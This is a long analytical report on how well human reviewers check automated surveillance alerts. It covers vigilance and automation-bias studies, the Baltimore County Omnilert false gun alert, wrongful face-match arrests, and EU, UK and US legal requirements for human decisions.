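The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, has automated a step that comes before choosing a target. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in 2025 that the agency had begun sending out intelligence products that "no human hands" had helped produce, according to Breaking Defense. These products use a standard template that labels them as machine-made.

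Such a report might count the aircraft at an airfield and compare the total with last week's. Software can detect and classify the aircraft, fill in the template and send it out without an analyst. Satellites collect far more images than analysts can study, so this is a reasonable use of automation if nobody would otherwise look at the image. But it also means nobody can correct a mistake before it reaches the reader. If the agency sent 1,000 such reports a day and 2 per cent contained a serious error, commanders would receive 20 wrong reports daily, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

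A false report can also lead to a second one that seems to confirm it. Suppose software mistakes a row of fuel trucks for missile launchers, and a second program uses that report to choose the next area to photograph. The second program may make the same mistake with the new image, especially if developers trained both programs on similar pictures. An officer would then have two reports of launchers, although no person had examined either image.

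More people can intervene here than with an automatic fine, because the reports do not order attacks. The commander who receives one can ask an analyst to check the original image before acting on it. If the commander does not ask, the last person able to stop a strike may have seen only the software's description of the trucks.

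## How well human reviewers check machine alerts

Companies and public bodies often answer worries about surveillance software by saying that a person always makes the final decision. After software mistook Taki Allen's crisps for a gun, the superintendent of schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, said it had done its job by sending an alert "for humans to take a look", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

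Requiring a person to approve every action protects people only to the extent that reviewers catch the system's mistakes. Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts and 100 of them are false. If reviewers reject 90 of the false alerts, 10 people suffer the consequences of a mistake, compared with 80 if reviewers reject only 20. In both cases, the agency can truthfully say that a person approved every action.

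### Attention during a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on why radar operators miss signals late in a watch. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this decline comes from mental fatigue and how much from boredom.

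Software that detects intruders spares a guard this kind of watching, but checking its alerts can bring the problem back, because the guard must watch for the software's mistakes. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite experiments in which people compared pairs of faces, as border officers do with travellers and their passports. Over a single long session, participants became considerably worse at noticing that two faces belonged to different people. They also did worse under time pressure.

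People also miss rare things more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

Reviewers see few false alerts from the best systems. Only about one in 170 of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition alerts in 2026 was false, so an officer who approved every alert would be right more than 99 per cent of the time and would get little practice at spotting mistakes. Better software would still reduce the number of mistakes that get past reviewers. If reviewers missed false alerts at the rates in the baggage experiment, they would miss 16 false alerts in every 1,000 alerts when 10 per cent were false, but only three when 1 per cent were.

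### Choosing a face from a list

Even an attentive reviewer may find it hard to tell whether two pictures show the same stranger. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this with a task from the Australian passport office in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). When someone applies for a passport, software searches existing passport photographs for similar faces, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name. It returns a *candidate list* of the closest matches, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the applicant.

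In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 such lists. Each list had eight photographs, which the software had chosen from more than a million. Half the lists included an older picture of the applicant. The students had to pick it out or say that it was absent, with no time limit. They were right 45 per cent of the time for adults, 41 per cent for adolescents and 39 per cent for children. Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50 per cent without catching any fraud.

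The task was hard because the software had filled the list with people who looked like the applicant, and because the two pictures of each adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. Checking a live alert against a recent custody photograph should be easier. But people also make mistakes when they compare a photograph with someone standing in front of them. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone else.

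In the 2015 study's second experiment, 24 passport officers with an average of eight years in the job did no better than 48 untrained people. One likely reason is that officers seldom find out which of their decisions were wrong, so they learn little from experience. Seven specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, scored about 20 percentage points higher than the other groups. That sample is small, but such a large difference suggests that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal.

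Tests of the software alone can overstate how well the whole system works. If the software puts the right person on 90 per cent of its lists, but reviewers recognize that person only half the time, the system finds 45 per cent of the people it searches for.

### How a stated verdict changes a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer usually sees the software's conclusion before reaching their own. This can cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite evidence against it. Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces with labels that supposedly came from face recognition software. The labels were right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). People did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even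 when the researchers told them to ignore the labels.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some volunteers first saw a verdict of "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human. Others saw no verdict. The verdict shifted the ratings by about the same amount whichever source it was attributed to.

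The volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with or without a verdict, so they were still looking at the faces. But after a verdict of "same person", they needed less resemblance to call two faces a match.

In a simple model of such judgements, suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the machine's verdict accepts 77 per cent of true matches and 23 per cent of false ones. A modest drop in the reviewer's threshold for accepting a match could raise these figures to 85 and 33 per cent. The reviewer would then accept more true matches, but also over 40 per cent more false ones. A face recognition alert always indicates a match, so it always pushes the reviewer towards a lower threshold.

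Face recognition software influences people's judgments more when the faces are harder to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the software's verdicts influenced people more when the faces wore masks. The 2025 study found that people also rely more on the software when they are short of time. Grainy pictures and hurried reviews are common in surveillance, so operators may rely on the software most when it is most likely to be wrong.

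Trusting the software is often sensible, however. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that modern systems are often much better than the average person at matching faces. It reports that help from the software improved people's detection of rare mismatches, although it could also bias them. A person and a machine do better together only if the person corrects the machine's errors and otherwise defers to it. A reviewer who overruled good software on a hunch would usually make the decision less accurate. Reviewers can add most by using information the software lacks, such as what the flagged person says when an officer asks their name.

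Most of these experiments used volunteers who had nothing at stake. A police officer might be more careful, because a mistake could lead to a wrongful stop. But an officer who has seen a system be right a hundred times has more reason to trust it than a volunteer who was shown labels that were wrong a fifth of the time.

### Eighteen seconds per alert

Suppose a control room receives 600 alerts an hour and three agents share them equally. Each alert then gets

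3 × 3,600 seconds / 600 = 18 seconds.

An Israeli intelligence officer said he spent about as long on each bombing target as these agents have for each alert, which is about 18 seconds. That may be enough time to compare two faces, but not to watch the previous few minutes of video or call someone at the scene. If each agent takes a ten-minute break every hour, the time falls to 15 seconds. If the agency requires two people to check each alert, it falls to nine seconds, even without breaks.

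Alerts also arrive unevenly. In a standard model of queues with random arrivals, about seven in ten alerts would still have to wait if three agents took an average of 15 seconds to check each one. If the agents took 25 seconds, they could handle only 432 alerts an hour and would have more than 1,300 left over after an eight-hour shift. The agency would then have to hurry the checks, raise the threshold and miss more real events, or ignore some alerts, as overstretched Border Patrol agents reportedly do with alerts from towers.

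If one alert in a hundred is real, each agent sees 198 false alerts and two real ones an hour. Heavy workloads can also lead people to reject correct alerts, because they may get used to dismissing false ones. Zhou and colleagues cite research that found surveillance technology often adds to officers' mental load instead of reducing it.

### Officers in the London trials

Fussey and Murray (2019), researchers at the University of Essex, watched how police handled alerts during six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition. Of the 42 alerts the researchers could assess, staff monitoring the system judged 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Fourteen of the people stopped were the wrong person, which left eight of the 42 alerts confirmed as correct.

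The staff rejected 16 alerts. Even if every rejection was right, they caught only 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or about half. Although the formal procedure included a human check, Fussey and Murray also saw some officers in the street approach people before the staff had finished checking the match, and described a "presumption to intervene".

The trials ended in 2019, and the software has become far more accurate since. In the year to September 2025, the system falsely flagged ten people, and officers approached six of them. Officers therefore caught at most four of the mistakes by checking the alerts first, and fewer if they tried to approach some of those four people but failed to reach them. Ten cases are too few to show whether officers have become better at rejecting false alerts.

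Officers did not arrest any of the six, so speaking to them seems to have corrected the remaining mistakes, though this is not always quick. Shaun Thompson, the youth worker whom the system confused with his brother in 2024, has said that officers held him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints after he had shown them identity documents.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

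Human reviewers caught the software's mistake in the case of Taki Allen, but armed police came anyway. On 20 October 2025, Allen, who was 16, was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. He had a bag of Doritos. Software made by Omnilert, a Virginia company, was searching the school's camera footage for objects that looked like guns.

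Omnilert's monitoring staff made the first human check. They review alerts that exceed a threshold before passing them to the school, as Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?*, and they approved this one. An Omnilert spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held" and still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

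The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review it and cancel it |
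| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them, searched them and found no weapon. CBS News reported that the cancellation came after the search, but according to the school district's timeline and the students' complaint, it came more than ten minutes before the principal's call.

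Maryland's education inspector general investigated why the cancellation failed to stop the police, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, which could have made her miss the later text cancelling it. She said she noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who told her they had already cleared the school grounds.

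WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* says that, according to the lawsuit, the principal "overrode" the cancellation, which suggests that she knew of it. The inspector general's account makes that less likely, as does the summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. According to the summary, she sent a screenshot to the school's police officer without checking whether the alert was still active.

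Cancelling the alert stopped further action within Omnilert's system, but anyone who had received it could still report it by phone. The officers set out in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". A principal's report sounds like an eyewitness account, but hers was based on the image that the reviewers had already rejected.

The officers may have had a last chance to notice the mistake. Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* reports that, according to a lawyer for the students, all the officers had photographs of the boy holding the bag. The students' lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, alleges that the officers did not look at the picture before drawing their guns. The police said shortly after the incident that they had responded appropriately to the information they had. No court has yet ruled on the lawsuit's claims.

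The complaint also says the software gave the alert a 90 per cent confidence rating. Like a face-matching score, this is not the probability that the alert is right. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts had required staff to notify the police. Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm for human review because missing a real gun would be worse. That is reasonable if the reviewers' decision is final, and the company now says "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

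Workload does not explain the failure. Another of the students' lawyers claims that the district has 12 false alerts a day, which would leave the safety office plenty of time to study each one. In this case, the office found the mistake within two minutes. Poor training may have contributed. The district said it had trained administrators in person, but the inspector general could not confirm this because there were no attendance records.

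The inspector general recommended using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, holding training twice a year, and reconsidering how many people receive alerts. As a more direct remedy, the Lawyers' Committee proposes that the police dispatch system automatically record cancellations and that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending anyone. That could have stopped the police response even though the principal had missed the message, if the dispatcher knew the report came from an alert.

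### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Police have also arrested innocent people after using face recognition to search stored photographs. These searches are usually less urgent than live alerts, so detectives have time to look for other evidence. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after such matches, and that basic steps such as checking alibis could have prevented most of the arrests. The table includes a later case from New York, which the New York Times reported in August 2025.

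| Person arrested | Evidence police relied on | What they did not check or disregarded |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | A match with a photograph on a fake driving licence | His whereabouts about 30 miles away, and fingerprints and DNA from the scene |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | A match, and a security contractor who chose him from a set of photographs | His whereabouts, and the fact that the contractor had seen only the video of the theft |
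| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | A match, and the victim's choice from a set of photographs | Whether the suspect was visibly pregnant, as she was at eight months |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | A match, and the victim's choice from a set of photographs | His phone's location, and the fact that he was about eight inches taller than the suspect described |

In three of these cases, a person seemed to confirm the match. But face recognition software searches a large collection for whoever most resembles the suspect, so a wrong match is likely to be a close lookalike. A witness who then sees the lookalike's photograph beside several less similar ones will probably choose it too. The witness's choice largely repeats the resemblance that the software found, though a detective may treat it as separate evidence. An alibi, a fingerprint or a difference in height would be a better test because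 none of them depends on the face.

Detroit agreed to rules of this kind when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or show witnesses a photograph of the matched person unless other evidence links that person to the crime.

Nobody can work out from the known cases how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest, because there is no full count of the searches and police do not always tell defendants that they used the software. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence might never learn that the case began with a mistaken match.

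### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring a person to supervise an algorithm can make matters worse. He compared 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, such as reliably recognizing when an algorithm is wrong.

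The policies can do harm by making flawed systems seem safe. Suppose a police force would reject a face recognition program that was wrong in one alert in five. If the vendor promises that an officer will check every alert, the force might buy it, even though the officer catches only half the errors and one approved alert in nine is still wrong. When an innocent person is arrested, the force can blame the officer for not checking properly, although the people who bought the program created the problem. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm.

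The main reply to Green is that human checks fail under bad conditions, and that agencies can improve those conditions. Reviewers need training, enough time, evidence that does not come from the same software, and the power to refuse. There is good evidence that training and time help. Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave professional facial examiners up to three months to compare 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They measured accuracy as the chance of rating a randomly chosen matching pair as more alike than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. The typical examiner scored 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students and 0.96 for the best software.

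The same study supports keeping the reviewer's judgement separate from the software's. When the researchers averaged an examiner's ratings with those of the best program, the typical combination scored a perfect 1.0. The examiners had not seen the program's ratings, so the two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging cancelled many of them out. A reviewer who sees "match" before looking at the faces loses some of this benefit. But the test used only 20 pairs of faces, and the examiners had three months to complete it, far longer than an officer in the street would have.

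Choosing reviewers for their natural ability may help less. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) tested students on the passport office's candidate lists and found that selecting people by their scores on standard face-matching tests improved accuracy only slightly. Combining several people's answers helped more. An agency could do this for a few serious cases, but having three people judge each case separately triples the staff time.

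The evidence that letting reviewers reject alerts helps is weaker. In Baltimore County, trained staff with the power to cancel an alert caught the mistake at once, which suggests that human review is not always a formality. The boys were still handcuffed because the cancellation did not bind everyone else who had the alert.

Green is therefore too pessimistic if he means that people can't catch a machine's errors, but he is right that a policy shouldn't assume they will. An agency can check whether its reviewers catch errors by secretly adding known false alerts to the queue and counting how many they reject. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The results may show that the reviewers need more time, which is expensive. At two minutes each, the 600 alerts an hour in the earlier example would need 20 agents instead of three.

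## What the law requires of human decision-makers

Trained reviewers with enough time can catch many of a machine's mistakes, but an agency might not employ them unless the law requires it. Most laws let software detect, classify and follow people without anyone's approval. Those that do require a human decision differ on the step at which a person must make it.

Suppose police in a European city want to find an armed robbery suspect by comparing the face of everyone who enters the main station with his photograph. The law could require a judge to approve the search before it starts, or an officer to check a match before anyone makes an arrest. It could also let the police act on a match first and give the arrested man a right to have a person reconsider the decision. A judge can refuse a search that is too broad, but only someone who looks at the match can notice that the system has identified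 the wrong man.

### Live facial recognition by police in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human decisions both before and after a live search. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public. Biometric identification means recognizing people by their faces, gait or other physical or behavioural features. The Act makes exceptions for three purposes: to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack; and to find suspects in crimes that the Act lists and that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

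Armed robbery is on the list, so the police could look for Marek, but only if their country has passed a law allowing it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that member states can choose whether to allow the exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, the police can start first, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

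The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. London's watchlists of about 18,000 faces would probably not meet the law's conditions, because a judge would have to find the search for all of those people strictly necessary.

Once the software reports a match, no decision with "an adverse legal effect on a person" may rest solely on its output under Article 5(3). An arrest is clearly such a decision. Walking up to Marek and asking his name may not be, so the rule might allow software to send an officer to him before anyone has checked the match. The Act doesn't specify how much human involvement keeps a decision from resting "solely" on the software. An officer who glances at the two photographs and agrees could arguably satisfy the wording.

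The ban also depends on what counts as real-time. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) distinguishes live systems from those that search recordings later, which the Act allows more freely. The definition of real-time includes short delays, so police can't escape the ban by waiting a minute before comparing faces, but the definition doesn't specify a maximum delay. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law to let police use facial recognition for minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march. These offences are far below the four-year threshold, so whether the Act forbids the practice depends on how soon police compare the faces.

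Article 5(1)(h) doesn't apply to a shop that scans its customers, because the shop isn't enforcing the law on the state's behalf. Eurasia Review notes that the article's limits also don't automatically extend to tracking without biometrics, such as following someone from camera to camera by their red jacket.

The EU separately bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them. Under EU law, profiling includes analysing a person's movements. A system that flagged drivers as likely smugglers from their routes alone, as the US Border Patrol's appears to, would therefore be hard to defend in the EU. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

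### Two people to verify a match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. Nobody using one may take any "action or decision" based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This would apply even to a guard who only wanted to ask a shopper's name.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses half of the false matches, together they miss a quarter. In practice they will probably miss more, because a close lookalike tends to fool both. The Act's introductory notes, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allow the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers and say that having the system log each check automatically may be enough. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified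 the results, so an investigator could at least ask them what they did.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities do not need the two separate checks if EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. This exception, which does not cover businesses such as supermarkets, allows national parliaments to remove the second reviewer where a mistake could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

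The exception removes only the two-person requirement. Article 14 also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The rule covers systems that border authorities use to detect people, so it would apply to a tower like those in Arizona if a European border force bought one. The tower could still find and follow people without anyone watching, as long as a person could step in.

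The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since volunteers in the face-matching experiments followed the software's labels even after researchers told them to ignore the labels.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but kept in force the limits on live identification by police.

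| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prior approval for live biometric identification by police, and no adverse decision based solely on its output | 2 February 2025 |
| Design that allows human oversight, and two people to verify a match | 2 December 2027 |
| Approval for searching recordings to find a particular suspect | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

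According to the regulation, the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were not ready in time. Companies would have struggled to prove that they complied with unfinished standards. But the delay also postpones duties that need no technical standard, such as having a second person compare two photographs.

A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a model before December 2027 can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities using such a system have until August 2030 to comply, while a private company may never have to unless the design changes significantly. A police force that buys an existing product in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the two-person rule applied, and its country could exempt it from the rule altogether.

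The postponed rule on recordings would require police to seek approval within 48 hours from a judge, or another authority whose decisions are binding, when they search for a particular suspect. They would not need approval to
first identify a possible suspect from objective facts. If a camera had filmed the robbery, detectives could compare the robber's face with stored photographs without approval, but once they had Marek's name, they would need it to trace him through the station's recordings. The rule would also bar adverse decisions based solely on the search result. Until it applies, any such limits have to come from older data protection law.

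### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the right applies only to decisions about an individual that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards.

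*Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* points out that automated decisions in policing ordinarily fall under the Law Enforcement Directive rather than the more familiar GDPR, and calls the law in this area underdeveloped. Article 11 of the directive, printed in *Chapter II Principles* (2020), requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Member states may authorize such decisions by law if they provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

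Under this exception, a decision authorized by law can take effect before a person looks at it. For example, a person reviews an automatic fine only if the driver who received it asks. Without an authorizing law, somebody must take part before the decision is made. Both laws require further safeguards if the decision uses sensitive data, which includes faces processed to identify people.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set a stricter rule for the systems EU countries use to compare airline bookings with police databases and with criteria for suspicious travel. Staff must individually review every match, using clear and objective criteria, before the authorities act on it, and the passenger doesn't have to ask for the review. The court also barred self-learning systems that could change the criteria for suspicious travel without human review. Figures before the court suggested that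 in 2018 and 2019 individual reviews had cleared at least five of every six people flagged.

### When an alert is itself the decision

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if a company could pass its software's conclusion to someone else and say that the other person decided. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) addresses this problem. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

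The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision because it hadn't made it, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU agreed, and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its warning of "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score counted only as a preparatory step.

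The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. A poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

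The ruling concerned loans, and it is uncertain how the court would apply it to camera surveillance. The closest parallel in surveillance is the arrangement in New Orleans, where a non-profit organization chose the watchlist and its software sent names and locations to officers' phones. If a similar organization operated in Germany and officers stopped nearly everyone it flagged, the organization could say that the police made the stops, while the police couldn't explain why a name was on the list, which is the same gap as in SCHUFA. A court would have good reason to treat the alert as the decision, at least if it considered a police stop a significant effect.

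London's system would be a harder case if EU law applied there. The police run both the software and the response, so responsibility is not split between two organizations. Officers also reject some alerts. In the early trials, staff dismissed more than a third, so many alerts did not lead to a stop. A court would more likely ask whether the officers' check was meaningful than treat the alert itself as the decision.

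However, how often officers follow the alerts is an imperfect test, because even careful officers will accept nearly every alert from accurate software. A court would also need to know what evidence they saw, how long they had, and whether they rejected the false alerts.

A border tower's alert probably wouldn't qualify. It shows that a person is present but doesn't determine what should happen to them, and agents don't respond to some alerts. The case would be stronger if the alert automatically launched a drone and agents then detained almost everyone the drone found.

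SCHUFA may also not apply to police alerts, because it interpreted the GDPR and not the Law Enforcement Directive. The two laws' articles on automated decisions use similar words, so the court would probably give "decision" the same meaning in both. Even if it did, a parliament could authorize the alerts by law, provided that the law included safeguards. Those safeguards would not necessarily include human review before every decision.

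### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the EU's rules when it left but has since loosened them. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organizations may generally let software make significant decisions if they tell the person affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old prohibition largely survives for decisions that use sensitive data. For the police, sensitive data includes facial images processed to identify people, so software can't order an arrest based on a face match unless the law authorizes it. Number plates aren't sensitive data, so the prohibition doesn't apply to automatic speeding fines.

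The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording should prevent a force from relying on an officer who merely presses a button. But the Act sets no minimum time or standard of evidence, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Police can withhold the safeguards in some cases, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, which may be after it has caused harm.

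British courts have paid more attention to what happens before the cameras go on. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, mainly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. The force had argued that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The judges accepted this as a valuable safeguard but held that it didn't replace checking the software, since people also misidentify faces.

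The second major challenge failed. Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police's system had confused with his brother, and Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's September 2024 policy, which covers overt use of live facial recognition, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). They argued that the policy still gave officers too much discretion. They did not claim that the technology was inherently unlawful, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026). On 21 April 2026 two judges dismissed the claim. They found the policy compatible with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports.

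The ruling therefore supports the Met's rules for choosing places and watchlists, but it doesn't establish that an officer's check of a match is good enough. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that the claimants' narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered. The ruling may also not be final, since *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that it was set to be appealed.

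No statute specific to police facial recognition governed either case. The courts relied on human rights, data protection and equality law, and on the forces' own policies. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework and a new oversight body. A statute could make the Met's instruction to verify every match a legal duty. At present the force can change its policy, provided the new version still complies with the general law.

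### Federal guidance and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The closest federal rule for government agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This resembles the SCHUFA test, because an agency can't avoid the label merely by having an official sign the decision. The memo lists several uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including using biometrics to identify people in public places.

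Under the memo, agencies had until April 2026 to make high-impact systems meet a set of minimum practices or stop using them. They must test each system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. They must also provide suitable human oversight, but they decide at which step. Senior officials can waive the requirements, and the memo doesn't cover national security systems or the local police, who make most American arrests.

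Three months after the memo, Congress required border towers bought with the new funds to be autonomous. The two policies are compatible, because the towers have to find and follow people without continuous human control, while the memo concerns decisions with significant effects. If CBP treats a tower's alert as only a reason for an agent to look, it can argue that the alert isn't a principal basis for detaining anyone. But federal law now sets a minimum for what a tower must do without a person, without setting a comparable minimum for what the agent must do afterwards.

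Some states have stricter rules. Washington's facial recognition law, in force since July 2021, requires agencies to ensure "meaningful human review" when they use the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewers must have training and the authority to change the decision. Police there generally need a warrant to identify people in real time, except in emergencies, so a person must decide both before the search and after the match. Since October 2024, Maryland has barred police from using a facial recognition match as the only basis for probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest.

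The Spokesman-Review reports that more than a dozen US states regulate facial recognition, police drones or number-plate readers, but that the country has no consistent framework. A person misidentified in Seattle therefore has protections that someone in another state may lack, even if both police forces bought the same software. California and Utah have also passed laws requiring police officers to disclose when they use generative AI to write reports.

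### Limits under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It has no rule on who must check a machine's output, but an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and an alert may not provide it. In 2009 a plate reader in San Francisco misread one digit of Denise Green's license plate and reported her car as stolen. Officers stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her without first comparing the plate with the alert. In 2014 a federal appeals court let her lawsuit proceed, noting that an unconfirmed alert did not by itself justify a stop.

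Green's case comes close to requiring a person to check the machine's result before acting. But the check was unusually easy in that case because an officer could read the plate. Confirming a face is much harder, and a court might still find that an officer who looked and wrongly confirmed a match acted reasonably.

*Whren v. United States* (1996) weakens this protection for drivers. The Supreme Court held that a traffic offence justifies a stop whatever the officer's real motive. If Border Patrol software flags a journey and a deputy then stops the car for a dangling air freshener, a court can uphold the stop based on that offence alone, without examining the software. Prolonging the stop or searching the car needs further justification, which the driver can also challenge.

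The Constitution can also require a judge's approval before police collect or search records of people's movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records. A federal appeals court applied that reasoning to cameras in 2021. Baltimore had flown aircraft that photographed most of the city during daylight, and analysts could track people to and from a crime scene. The court ruled that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment even though each person appeared only as a dot, because the records could reveal where people lived and went.

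In January 2026 a federal judge in Virginia reached a different result for Norfolk's network of Flock plate readers, finding that it did not capture enough of drivers' movements for its use to count as a search. The distinction makes sense for a few cameras on main roads, but it gets weaker as a city adds cameras or shares records with its neighbours. If the network grows gradually, it may not be obvious when police should start seeking warrants.

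### Hong Kong, mainland China and Delhi

In Hong Kong, a police officer approves a SmartView search before it begins, whereas the EU's AI Act requires approval from a judge or an independent authority. The city's privacy ordinance has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, so it gives people no specific right to have a person check a match before officers act on it.

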